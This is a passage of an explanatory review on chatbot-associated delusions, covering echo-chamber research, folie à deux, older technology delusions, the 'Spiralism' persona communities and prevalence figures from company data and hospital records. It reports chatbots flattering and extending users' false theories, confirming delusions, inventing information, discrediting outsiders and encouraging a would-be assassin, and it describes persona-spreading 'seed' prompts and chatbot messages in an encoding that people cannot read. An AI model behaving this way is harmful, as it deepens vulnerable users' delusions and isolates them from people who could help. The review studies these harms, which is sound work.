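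The experiments were also very short. Participants typically talked for three minutes in the decision tasks, five to ten in the 2026 conspiracy studies and eight in the 2024 ones, while Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours. A single conversation leaves little time for the feedback in the formal models, and none for people to lose sleep or stop seeing friends. More time could also weaken a belief, since people may hear objections when they go home and talk to others. In the trial by Naveed and Fain, sycophancy did not prolong the conversations. People averaged 3.3 exchanges per discussion with the most sycophantic version and 3.6 with the one that put accuracy first. But these were set tasks, and participants had no particular reason to continue them.

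Finally, the participants were mostly ordinary adults from online survey panels, and the main results are averages. The 2026 conspiracy studies found large differences even within this group. The researchers estimated how much each participant's belief in a theory would differ depending on whether the chatbot argued for or against it. The difference was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users were harder to move. Both findings are relevant to the documented cases, in which users often trusted the chatbot deeply and used it constantly.

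Averages can also hide a very rare but severe reaction. If a chatbot could set off a delusion in 1 user in 10,000, an experiment with 1,500 people would have only about a 14% chance of including one such person. With 4,000 people the chance would be about 33%, and the researchers would probably dismiss a single case as a coincidence. Recruiting people with a history of psychosis and having a chatbot affirm their suspicions would be unethical, so experiments of this kind are unlikely to show whether such reactions occur.

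## Comparison with online echo chambers and earlier shared delusions

The experiments in the last section lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks. In families, on personal websites and on social media, people have sustained one another's unfounded beliefs for years. Psychiatric patients have had delusions about machines for more than two centuries. Comparing chatbots with these older cases helps show what is new about delusional spirals.

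### Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two problems that people often confuse when they call any setting in which everyone agrees an echo chamber. In an epistemic bubble, people do not hear other views. Someone who gets the news from friends with similar politics may miss important arguments, though nobody meant to hide them. In an echo chamber, people may hear other views but have learned to distrust those who hold them. Nguyen's main example is the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the mainstream media as a whole, taught listeners a private vocabulary and gave them reasons to think that anyone who disagreed was dishonest.

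Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. A person can leave a bubble as soon as they hear the missing argument. In an echo chamber, the same argument may strengthen the belief, because members expect to hear it from people they already consider dishonest. Nguyen thinks escaping an echo chamber may require a person to rebuild their beliefs almost from the beginning.

Nguyen also warns against counting the same evidence twice. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, someone reads several copies of the same newspaper and becomes surer of the headline with each one. Likewise, someone who chooses friends for liking a certain diet learns little when they all recommend it.

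When like-minded people discuss a question, they tend to end up with more extreme views, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. One explanation is that members mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favour. Another is that they want the group's approval. A chatbot can supply one-sided arguments, but a person talking to it alone has no group to impress.

### What researchers found on Facebook and X

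Del Vicario, Bessi and colleagues (2015), in *Echo chambers in the age of misinformation*, looked for closed communities in five years of public data from 67 Facebook pages about science or conspiracy theories. They gave each user a score based on ϱ, the share of the user's likes that went to conspiracy content:

σ = 2ϱ − 1

A user who gave 90% of their likes to conspiracy content scores 0.8, and one who gave 10% scores −0.8. When one user shared a post from another, the researchers multiplied their scores, so the product is positive if both lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways. The average product across a chain of shares was never negative, so posts travelled mainly between people with similar leanings. The largest chain for a conspiracy post had 2,422 sharers, compared with 952 for a science post.

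Conspiracy users also often liked or shared parodies, such as a report that chemtrails contained the active ingredient of Viagra. *Misinformation spreading on Facebook* (2017), an overview of this research, concludes that these users find a deliberately false story credible if it fits the conspiracy narrative. But a like or a share is weak evidence of belief, and some people who shared the Viagra story may just have found it funny.

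These communities differed in mood from most conversations with chatbots. Del Vicario, Vivaldo and colleagues (2016) found in *Echo Chambers* that users' involvement affected a community's emotional tone. According to the 2017 overview, comments grew more negative as users became more active and discussions grew longer, including on the science pages. Allan Brooks, by contrast, received hundreds of hours of praise from a chatbot.

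Corrections hardly reached the conspiracy community. *Debunking in a world of tribes* (Zollo, Bessi and colleagues, 2017) identified 9.8 million American users who gave at least 95% of their likes to conspiracy pages. Only about 118,000 of them, or 1.2%, had commented on a post that debunked a conspiracy theory. Those who did became more active on conspiracy pages afterwards. Users who had not engaged with a correction were 1.76 times as likely to stop interacting with conspiracy pages.

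The people who argued under debunking posts were already more talkative and may have been getting more involved in the subject anyway, so this pattern is weak evidence that correction backfires. Costello and colleagues' randomised experiments, in which a chatbot's rebuttals lowered conspiracy beliefs, are better evidence about the effect of correction. However, their participants had to read the rebuttals, which addressed their own reasons for believing. The Facebook data better show how rarely people read such rebuttals when nobody arranges it.

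Later researchers changed people's feeds and measured the effects. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how much of what users saw came from politically like-minded sources. The median American user got 50.4% from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than 75% from like-minded sources.

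In an experiment with 23,377 users, they then cut the like-minded share of posts from 53.7% to 36.2% for three months around the 2020 election. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including belief in false claims. The study was large enough to rule out even small effects, down to 0.12 standard deviations. However, news and political posts each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, and much of what replaced the like-minded posts came from neutral sources rather than political opponents.

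Removing a source may also fail to undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed. After seven weeks, those who had switched to the algorithmic feed held more conservative views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People had started following conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and they kept following those activists after it was switched off. Neither change affected how hostile people felt towards the other party.

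The evidence that ordinary users become extreme when their feed matches their views is therefore weak, which is a reason to be cautious about similar claims about chatbots. But these experiments measured average changes in political opinion, not what happens to the few people who join a small community built around one frightening belief.

### Websites about mind control and gang stalking

*‘Mind Control’ Experiences on the Internet* (Bell, Maiden and colleagues, 2006) examined ten personal websites whose authors described being targets of mind control. One author blamed the Dutch government and its network of transmitters, another blamed Canadian police with a "telepathic amplifier", and a third blamed ex-military neighbours. Three psychiatrists, who did not know the study's purpose, read these texts along with 30 accounts of cancer, depression and being stalked. All three judged every mind-control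 account delusional. Seven of the ten authors mentioned contact with psychiatric services.

The researchers then followed the links from these sites to see whether they formed a community. Sites in the resulting network were on average 1.6 links apart, compared with 4.5 in a random network of the same size. Two sites linked to the same site were also far more likely to be linked to each other than in the random network, though less likely than two friends of the same person in a university karate club were to be friends with each other. Following links from ten starting points tends to produce short paths, so the short average distance is weaker evidence of a community than it seems.

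The texts are better evidence that the writers were in contact. Several cited the same scientific paper about how people hear pulsed radio waves. They also cited the CIA's MKULTRA project, which really did test drugs on people without their consent, but each still blamed a different persecutor.

The American diagnostic manual of the time did not count shared beliefs as delusions. Bell and colleagues observe that a person could therefore "cure" a delusion by finding others online who shared it. This absurd result is a problem for the definition, but it does not show that joining such a community makes anyone better or worse.

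Members may feel better at first. Neuroanthropology's *Demons on the Web* (2008), a blog post about a newspaper report on these communities, quotes a janitor from Cincinnati who called it "a big relief to find the community". It also quotes an expert, Hoffman, who thought that a delusion fades unless it is "repetitively reinforced". If that is right, a chatbot available all night is worrying because it could keep reinforcing a delusion. But many people with paranoid delusions hold them for years while everyone around them disagrees, so delusions don't always need reinforcement from others to last.

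In gang stalking, a later form of persecutory belief, people who call themselves "targeted individuals" believe that a large network, often of thousands, is following and harassing them. *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)* reports that their evidence is frequently a long series of harmless acts, such as a stranger clearing his throat or giving them a dirty look. Many think the aim is to make them appear mentally ill so that nobody will believe them. A sister who suggests seeing a doctor then seems to them to be doing what the stalkers want. Nguyen describes this distrust of outsiders, which here extends to the people most likely to help.

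*The Phenomenology of Group Stalking ('Gang-Stalking')* (Sheridan, James and Roth, 2020) cites population data suggesting that up to 0.66% of women and 0.17% of men in Western countries may experience group stalking at some time in their lives. The paper identifies 24 core features in 50 accounts from the internet. The accounts may resemble one another because their writers have similar illnesses or have read the same websites, and online accounts alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

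According to *Social Semiotics of Gangstalking Evidence Videos on YouTube*, members of online gangstalking communities develop their belief system together but also dispute parts of it. A person who posts a video of a car they find suspicious may therefore hear from another believer who thinks the car is irrelevant. A sycophantic chatbot is less likely to provide even this limited check.

### QAnon, a story with many authors

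QAnon began in October 2017, when an anonymous writer called Q, who claimed to be a government insider, started posting on the message board 4chan. Followers came to believe that Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of child abusers among politicians and celebrities. Q's posts were often strings of hints and questions, which followers interpreted together. An early post predicted that Hillary Clinton would be arrested within days. When she was not, followers explained away the failure, and the story continued to grow.

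Many people helped write the QAnon story, but most participants mainly spread it. *Human trafficking and the growing malady of disinformation* cites an analysis of more than 800,000 tweets about QAnon from the summer of 2018, in which most users were spreading material rather than producing it.

A chatbot can replace the people who interpret clues for each other in an online community. A QAnon follower puzzled by an odd phrase from Q could wait for others to explain it and see where their explanations differed. Stein-Erik Soelberg uploaded a restaurant receipt to a chatbot and got an interpretation that involved his own mother. QAnon also had to interest other people to survive, while Soelberg's story about his mother and the receipt could continue even if nobody else believed it.

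### Folie à deux and separation

Delusions can pass between people without any technology. In 1877 the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux*, or "madness of two", in which one person takes on another's delusion. In their account, the more forceful person has the delusion first. The pair have lived closely together for a long time with little outside company, and the delusion is plausible enough to fit their shared hopes or fears.

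A shared delusion might develop between two sisters who live together and seldom have visitors. The elder becomes psychotic and insists that the neighbours are pumping gas through the wall. The younger argues with her for months, then begins to smell it too. When the elder goes into hospital and the younger stays with a cousin, the younger may stop smelling gas within weeks, while the elder remains convinced.

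Separating the two people became the traditional treatment because the second person sometimes recovers once they are apart. When this happens, psychiatrists call the condition *folie imposée*, or imposed madness. In *folie communiquée*, the second person resists the belief for longer but keeps it after separation, which suggests they have developed an illness of their own. Nearly all the evidence comes from case reports, and doctors often gave medication at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much separation helps by itself.

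Users often bring the original suspicion or theory to the chatbot, so the user resembles the elder sister and the chatbot the younger one. In that case, ending the conversations would remove an agreeable companion but would probably not cure the user. If the chatbot did most of the persuading, the user would be more like the younger sister, and the belief should weaken once the conversations stop.

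The people in the documented cases do not all fit the same role. Brooks gave up his discovery soon after an independent check, roughly as one would expect of the younger sister. Ms. A, the patient looking for her dead brother, had a second episode largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which suggests that she had become vulnerable in her own right or had been all along.

A chatbot also lacks the settled belief that makes the elder sister so persuasive. She will still believe in the gas tomorrow, and she will defend the belief against the cousin. If a user asks a chatbot about the same idea in a new conversation, with no stored memory, it may flatly reject the idea. It can also disagree with the user within a conversation, as ChatGPT did when it warned Ms. A that it could not replace her brother.

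### From the influencing machine to television

In 1919 the Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was producing their thoughts, movements and bodily sensations. In *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a review of 43 sources, Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026) report that these machines used the most advanced technology of the time but always had something inexplicable about them. Tausk thought the machine was a projection of the patient's own body.

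The machines in people's delusions changed as technology did. A study of 120 patients' records from Slovenia between 1881 and 2000 found that delusions of influence and control became more common after people acquired radio and television. In records from an American hospital between 1913 and 1999, researchers found growing numbers of delusions about radio, television, telephones and radar. More recently, five patients believed that their lives were being filmed and broadcast, and all referred to the 1998 film *The Truman Show*.

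Of 201 patients with delusions treated at an American clinic between 2016 and 2024, 104 had delusions involving technology. The odds of such a delusion rose by about 15% with each later year of admission. Some patients took a router resetting itself or a changed app logo as a sign of persecution. These figures describe the content of delusions in people who were already ill, so they do not show that technology made delusions more common.

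Patients could also have delusions about a technology they had never used. Bokhari and colleagues cite several reports of people with no experience of computers whose delusions involved the internet. The idea that someone could be watching through it was enough for a delusion to form.

This history makes it plausible that delusions about chatbots have new content but an old form, as the sceptics argue. Their theory is hard to test, however, because almost any new technology in a delusion can count as confirmation, as Bokhari and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that researchers should predict which themes will appear and disappear as technologies change, but nobody has yet done so.

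The usual reply to sceptics is that chatbots respond to what users say. Even *AI psychosis is not a new threat* accepts that books and films do not converse and that interaction may change the risk.

Bokhari and colleagues cite a classification in which a chatbot can set off symptoms, worsen existing ones, help write a harmful story, or become the subject of a delusion. Radio and television could easily be the subject of a delusion, but they could not help write the story because they did not respond to what the patient thought.

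This reply establishes only that a chatbot can contribute to delusions in a way that a television could not. It does not establish that more people fall ill as a result. A chatbot's answers can also help, because they can correct a frightened user's false belief, which a television cannot do. In a case from 2005, a clinician and a patient with a delusion about the internet tested the belief by using the internet together, and the results counted against it.

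### A chatbot compared with the older cases

The table sets out the main differences. It describes typical cases, and each column has exceptions.

| | Online community | *Folie à deux* | Delusion about radio or television | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the content | Some members, with many others passing it on | Mainly the person who fell ill first | The patient | The user and the chatbot |
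| How it reaches the person | Selected from what others have written | Directly from a companion | Reinterpreted from ordinary programmes | Generated in response to each message |
| Voices that agree | From a handful to millions | One | None | One |
| Speed of replies | Minutes to days | As soon as the companion speaks | No replies | Seconds, at any hour |
| Who else can see it | Often anyone | The household | Anyone can see the programme | Usually nobody |
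| Distrust of outsiders | Often taught | Often grows with isolation | Often part of the delusion | Not usually taught, but can develop |
| How people leave | By losing trust in the group, often with the loss of friends | Through separation, treatment or both | Usually through treatment | Through an outside check, an obvious error, treatment or loss of the chatbot |

The most important difference is probably that a chatbot generates its own material. The people who wrote about mind control cited the same few documents because those were all they could find. Brooks could not have found a forum about "chronoarithmics" before he and ChatGPT invented it. A community limits how private a belief can become, because other members have to recognise something of their own experience in it, but a chatbot removes that limit.

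The speed of replies matters because waiting gives people time to do something else. In Del Vicario and colleagues' data, about 40% of conspiracy posts finished spreading within five hours, which is fast for a rumour, but someone who posts a theory at midnight may still have to wait until morning for a response. Brooks could get an enthusiastic reply from the chatbot to every new thought without waiting, and he was losing sleep.

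A user may treat a chatbot as a summary of what experts know, in which case its agreement can carry more weight than that of thousands of strangers in an online community. Members of such a community know that the others are people like themselves.

The privacy of chatbot conversations removes another safeguard. The Facebook communities' posts were public, so researchers could study them, sceptics could comment and relatives could look. Almost nobody else saw Brooks's conversation while it was going on.

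### Is it an "echo chamber of one"?

Some writers call a conversation with an agreeable chatbot an "echo chamber of one". The phrase fits when a chatbot repeats a claim it made yesterday, because the user learns nothing new, just as they would from a second copy of the same newspaper. It also fits cases such as Brooks's, in which the user and the chatbot develop a private vocabulary and the chatbot explains why outsiders do not respond.

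In Nguyen's terms, though, most such conversations begin as bubbles. An echo chamber is a community that requires its members to share certain beliefs and trusts them much more than outsiders. A chatbot does not require loyalty, and it normally does not discourage the user from consulting a doctor or a mathematician. Other voices are missing because nobody else is in the conversation. This would explain why one sceptical reply from Gemini could help Brooks so much. The conversation becomes more like an echo chamber if the chatbot starts to discredit outsiders, as one did when it told a user that others had "worked very hard to suppress" the user's discovery.

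Nguyen had earlier described a "personal" echo chamber, which a person can create without anyone having bad intentions. It forms on subjects where no test can show who the real experts are, possibly including morality and art. By contrast, Brooks could have tested his code-breaking claim by trying the method on a message someone else had encrypted. Whether a chatbot has feelings is much harder to test, so a user who believes it does may find no check as decisive as the one that ended Brooks's belief.

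The word "echo" is also misleading, because a chatbot does more than repeat what the user says. It adds reasons, names and plans that the user had not thought of, and it sometimes disagrees.

### Spiralism: when users of chatbots form a group

Some people have combined the two kinds of reinforcement by forming communities around what their chatbots write. Adele Lopez describes them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay based on hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. Lopez found almost no sign of the pattern before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o.

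Typically, a user announces that they have "awakened" a chatbot, which has taken on a distinct character and writes about spirals, recursion and consciousness. The user posts its manifesto on forums about AI sentience and calls the two of them a "dyad". Over the next few weeks, the user posts about the chatbot instead of their earlier interests, and the chatbot writes more and more of the posts. Lopez calls the shared, almost religious doctrine "Spiralism". Many of the users receive the title "Flamebearer".

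Members exchange practical tools as well as beliefs. A "seed" is a prompt meant to bring out a similar character in another person's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5 and found that about half worked. A "spore" is a longer text that preserves one character so a user can restore it in a new conversation or on another company's model.

A seed works for the same reason as any other character description pasted into a chat. But a newcomer who tries one and reads a moving account of awakening may think they have repeated someone else's discovery. The group's many users are often using the same model, and sometimes the same prompt, so their results, like Nguyen's stack of identical newspapers, only appear to confirm one another independently.

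Lopez found that some users were upset to see their chatbot's insights in other people's posts and thought someone had copied or stolen them. The resemblance could have led them to suspect that the model produces this kind of text for many people, but in a community that expects AI to awaken everywhere at once, it looks like proof of that awakening.

The group also gives users the company of other people who take the story seriously, which a chatbot cannot provide. The chatbot can write doctrine and replies faster than any group of volunteers. Ordinary forums often removed the many posts that resulted, and Lopez reports that this frequently prompted users to set up their own forums. The removals protected other readers but also left believers where fewer people would object.

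Some users did little more than copy messages between two chatbots. One of these conversations switched to an encoding that people cannot read without converting it. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were posting. Like most of the people who tweeted about QAnon, they were spreading a story they had not written.

Lopez compares the chatbot characters to parasites because they spread with the help of people whose false beliefs they strengthen. Lopez takes seriously the possibility that some characters have intentions, but the comparison doesn't require it. A commenter objected that the essay ignores what the users believe, like an account of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions that Christians think it is true. The commenter argued that posting a chatbot's appeals is an understandable act of kindness for someone who thinks a conscious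 being is trapped and asking for help. Lopez replied that altruism was part of the explanation, but that the chatbots had also given users an inflated sense of their own importance.

The commenter's explanation needs fewer assumptions. People tend to keep and share the prompts with the most striking results, so seeds could become more effective over time even if no chatbot wanted anything. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's essay, calls the comparison worth exploring but notes that its use so far has been fairly descriptive, and asks what it would predict.

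These communities are much less well documented than the older ones. Lopez saw public posts and only a few transcripts, and did not report how many accounts fitted the pattern. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says users began a project, such as a website or a manifesto, in about 30% of cases. However that figure was reached, it may be too high, because people with a public project are easier to find than people who keep an awakened chatbot to themselves. Lopez also stresses that psychosis was the exception and that many cases seemed fairly benign.

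According to Lopez, people most often left after the chatbot told them a lie too blatant to ignore. Activity declined from 7 August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and many members grieved as if a friend or lover had died. Users campaigned for the model's return, and OpenAI restored it within days. By then, some members had gone back to posting about their old interests, while others were still writing seeds. The characters they had saved could run on other companies' models.

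## How often it happens, to whom, and whether the chatbot is the cause

Spiralism is easy to notice because its members post in public. Most conversations with chatbots are private, so researchers have looked for signs of AI-associated delusions in companies' usage data and hospital records. They have found small percentages in both, but the percentages measure different things.

### Counts from usage data

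OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

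OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives and that its 0.07% estimate may change substantially. When a condition is rare, even a low rate of false positives can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose the true share is 0.02%, and the system finds all of these people but also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users. It would then report 0.07%, and about 70% of the people it flagged would be false positives. The system also misses some people, so the true share could be higher than 0.07%.

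The estimate also doesn't measure harm from ChatGPT. A man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and tells ChatGPT about the voices he hears could count towards the 0.07%, even if ChatGPT replies sensibly.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) also examined the chatbot's replies in *Who's in Charge?*, the study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude that identified false precision as a common problem. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations from a week in December 2025, and another rated the rest. In 0.076% of all conversations (about 1 in 1,300), it found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which meant that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or made up information. Another measure, covering 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), was signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. Some users wrote things like "you've opened my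 eyes", and some appeared to have ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

The researchers looked for adopted beliefs in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so some of the 0.048% may not be among the 0.076% rated severe. The two figures therefore do not mean that nearly two thirds of the severe conversations misled the user.

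The study counted conversations, so one person with a long persecution story could account for many of them. Some of the adopted beliefs were fairly ordinary, such as the belief that a romantic interest had hidden feelings. But Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual distortion a likely lower bound, because they could not see what people did after a conversation ended. When they checked the model's ratings against human ones, more than 95% were within one level. However, "moderate" and "severe" are one level apart, so this check doesn't show that the severe category is accurate.

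### Counts from hospital records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions. He and two colleagues later searched for cases in the records of 53,974 patients of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services, covering September 2022 to June 2025. Notes on 126 patients contained "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or one of 20 alternative spellings. In 38 of these patients, chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for their mental illness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

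Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. Other patients' chatbot use seemed to worsen an eating disorder or suicidal thoughts. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to learn about their illness. The researchers warn that their figures do not show how common harm is, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots.

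Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee began a similar search after seeing more patients with delusions about AI, whereas the psychiatrist John Torous had seen no such wave at his clinic in Boston. Bergson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, searched patients' records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They kept only patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, and three raters read the notes. This left 73 patients:

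- 28 had psychosis that the raters linked with chatbot use.
- 17 used chatbots without any apparent effect on their psychosis.
- 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes gave no evidence that they had used a chatbot.

The first group made up 0.013% of the 215,712 people who received mental health care from the medical center between December 2022 and April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

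That percentage depends heavily on the denominator. The 215,712 include people treated for any mental health problem, whether or not they had psychosis or had ever used a chatbot. The same 28 patients are 62% of the 45 people with psychosis whose notes mention chatbot use. Neither percentage is the risk to a chatbot user with psychosis. Staff are more likely to write about a patient's chatbot use when they think it matters, which makes 62% too high. Lee (2026) points out in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article about the study, that chatbot use may go unrecorded if nobody asks about it, so 0.013% may be too low.

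Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers noted that this model was known for sycophancy. But about 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release, so at a steady rate about 16 cases would have appeared in that period anyway. Chatbots also gained many users during those years, and clinicians learned from press coverage to ask about them. The timing is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible.

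### Why the percentages cannot be compared

| Source | Denominator | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | People using ChatGPT in a given week | 0.07% | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million conversations with Claude | 0.076% | Replies with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality |
| Sharma and colleagues | The same conversations | 0.048% | Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief |
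| Aarhus University | 53,974 psychiatric patients over almost three years | 38 patients (0.07%) | Apparent harm of any kind to a patient's mental health |
| Bergson and colleagues | 215,712 mental health patients over more than three years | 28 patients (0.013%) | Psychosis that raters linked with chatbot use |

Three of these results are coincidentally close to 0.07%. OpenAI's estimate includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT. The Claude figure includes conversations with people who have no illness. The Danish figure includes patients who have eating disorders but no delusions. Counting only the 11 Danish patients with delusions gives 0.02%, which is closer to the Vanderbilt result, though the two hospital systems searched for different words and treat different patients.

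The figures also cover different periods. Multiplying OpenAI's weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, because many of the same people would show signs of illness week after week and be counted each time. People like Allan Brooks, who recovered without going to hospital, may never appear in psychiatric records.

### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object

The Vanderbilt raters also judged the chatbot's part in each case, using four roles that Torous had proposed with the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux, who represents patients' views on a Harvard advisory board. Torous explained the roles to the Harvard Gazette.

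A chatbot is a catalyst if it sets off psychotic symptoms in someone who has never had a psychotic illness, and an amplifier if it makes existing symptoms worse. Torous gives the example of a patient who is managing an illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake at night and away from other people.

A chatbot acts as a co-author when it helps develop a story that leads the user to take risks. In 2021, a British teenager broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, and court records later showed that a chatbot had encouraged his belief that he was an assassin. Finally, a chatbot can be the object of a delusion, as when someone developing schizophrenia believes that it has supernatural powers. Torous thinks this person would probably develop schizophrenia even without the chatbot.

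At Vanderbilt, the chatbot was an amplifier for 18 of the 28 patients (64%), the object for 6 (21%) and a catalyst for only 3 (11%). It was presumably a co-author for the remaining patient.

Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, so these cases don't show that chatbots mostly affect people with a long history of psychosis. The amplifier group had 18 patients, so at least 7 of them were in a first episode. Torous describes amplification as affecting people with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, which someone in a first episode usually would not have. The raters therefore seem to have used the category more broadly, perhaps to include patients whose symptoms had started earlier in the same episode. If so, whether a patient is classed as "catalyst" or "amplifier" may depend on whether the first suspicious thought came a few days before or after the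 first long conversation, which is hard to establish from a doctor's notes.

The small number of catalysts doesn't show that chatbots rarely make a decisive difference either. A woman who has vaguely distrusted her neighbours for years without becoming ill might spend a month with a chatbot that confirms her suspicions, and then need hospital treatment. The chatbot would probably count as an amplifier, even though she might have stayed well without it. For another patient, a chatbot classed as an amplifier might only have brought an unavoidable episode forward by a week.

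Another 28 patients had delusions about AI, but there was no evidence that they had used a chatbot. Counting them would have doubled the number of cases. Some may have used a chatbot without telling anyone, but it is plausible that many had not, since people have also had delusions about the internet without ever going online.

### Illness can lead people to chatbots

Only 29% of the patients with delusions about AI but no evidence of chatbot use were in a first episode, as were 3 of the 17 whose chatbot use seemed neutral. The share was much higher among patients whose psychosis the raters linked with a chatbot. To explain the difference, Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that early psychosis is confusing and that people in this state are "hungry for answers". A chatbot offers answers at any hour and may strengthen a frightening interpretation that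 has just begun to form.

But if this is right, the illness came before the heavy chatbot use. Psychosis often develops over months, with milder symptoms at first. A student who is becoming ill might start to sleep badly, avoid friends and wonder whether strangers are sending signals. He would then have more time alone and more questions he does not want to ask anyone he knows. By the time he reaches hospital, his parents may remember months of late-night conversations and conclude that the chatbot made him ill. His records would look much the same whether the chatbot had caused his illness, worsened it or had no effect.

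In July 2025, Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 and screened them for early signs of psychosis with a standard questionnaire. They classified 241 of the 846 chatbot users as at elevated risk. People who had used chatbots had about the same average risk score as people who never had, but users at elevated risk used chatbots more intensively than other users and discussed more personal matters with them. This association would be expected whether chatbot use raises the risk of psychosis or people already at risk use chatbots more.

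| Survey answer | Low risk | Elevated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a chatbot several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% |
| Sees a chatbot as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% |
| Has discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI | 3.6% | 17.8% |
| Has learned from AI how people are spying on or monitoring them | 3.3% | 13.3% |

Some of this association may come from overlap between the questions. Someone who reports suspicious thoughts on a screening questionnaire is more likely to report suspicious thoughts about AI, whether or not AI contributed to them. A high score is not a diagnosis, and most young people with a high score will not develop psychosis. Buck and Maheux surveyed each person only once and say the direction of influence remains unclear.

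### How many cases would coincide by chance

Psychosis was fairly common before chatbots existed. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies of people aged 18 to 64 and estimated that 26.6 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. If a billion people use chatbots and fall ill at that rate, then:

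1,000,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 = 266,000 new cases a year

That is a little over 5,000 cases a week. If everyone in this group uses a chatbot at least weekly, each person who becomes ill will have used one within a week of onset, even if chatbots have no effect on psychosis.

Most of them will have asked about homework or recipes. But even if only 1 in 100 had discussed their strange beliefs with the chatbot at length, there would be 2,660 alarming chat histories a year. That proportion is plausible, since earlier surveys summarised in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* found that about 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. Journalists could therefore find many cases even if chatbots had caused none of them.

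The 266,000 is a rough figure. Statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of 220,000 to 317,000, the rates varied widely between studies, and almost four fifths of the studies came from Europe. Chatbot users are also not a random sample of adults, since many are young, and psychosis often begins early in adult life. In *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders*, a study from the east of England, half of the patients were under 24 when they first contacted services.

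By the same calculation, chatbots could be making thousands of people ill around the world without Torous noticing a wave in his clinic. If they set off psychosis in 1 of every 100,000 users each year, 10,000 additional people would become ill, but the yearly rate would rise only from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000. A clinic that normally sees 100 new patients a year would see about 104.

Someone who uses a chatbot may become psychotic by coincidence, but coincidence doesn't explain why they come to hold a particular belief. Brooks's chat log shows ChatGPT praising, naming and extending his theory step by step, which is not a coincidence however common psychosis is. Nobody knows how often mentally healthy people came to believe in imaginary discoveries before chatbots, so there is no base rate to compare with cases like his.

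### Who may be at risk

Some of the likely risk factors can contribute to psychosis without a chatbot. Torous mentions a family history of psychotic illness, staying up all night and social isolation. Drugs can also bring on psychosis. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a patient with substance-induced psychosis and delusions involving AI, a case similar to that of the man who talked to ChatGPT after taking psilocybin.

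Other possible risk factors concern how people use the chatbot. Torous lists very long conversations, with thousands of messages, and the belief that the chatbot is sentient. He thinks talking to it by voice instead of text might also increase the risk. He bases this list on public reports of harm, where these factors often appear. To know whether they increase the risk, researchers would also need to know how often they appear among people who come to no harm.

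Sharma and colleagues could make this kind of comparison among the Claude conversations with at least moderate potential for harm. Signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it. These two factors were more strongly associated with actual harm than dependence on the chatbot or a personal crisis was. "Harm" here includes actions that users regretted as well as distorted beliefs. The association may also be partly circular, because someone who believes that Claude is divine is both treating it as an authority and showing signs of a distorted belief.

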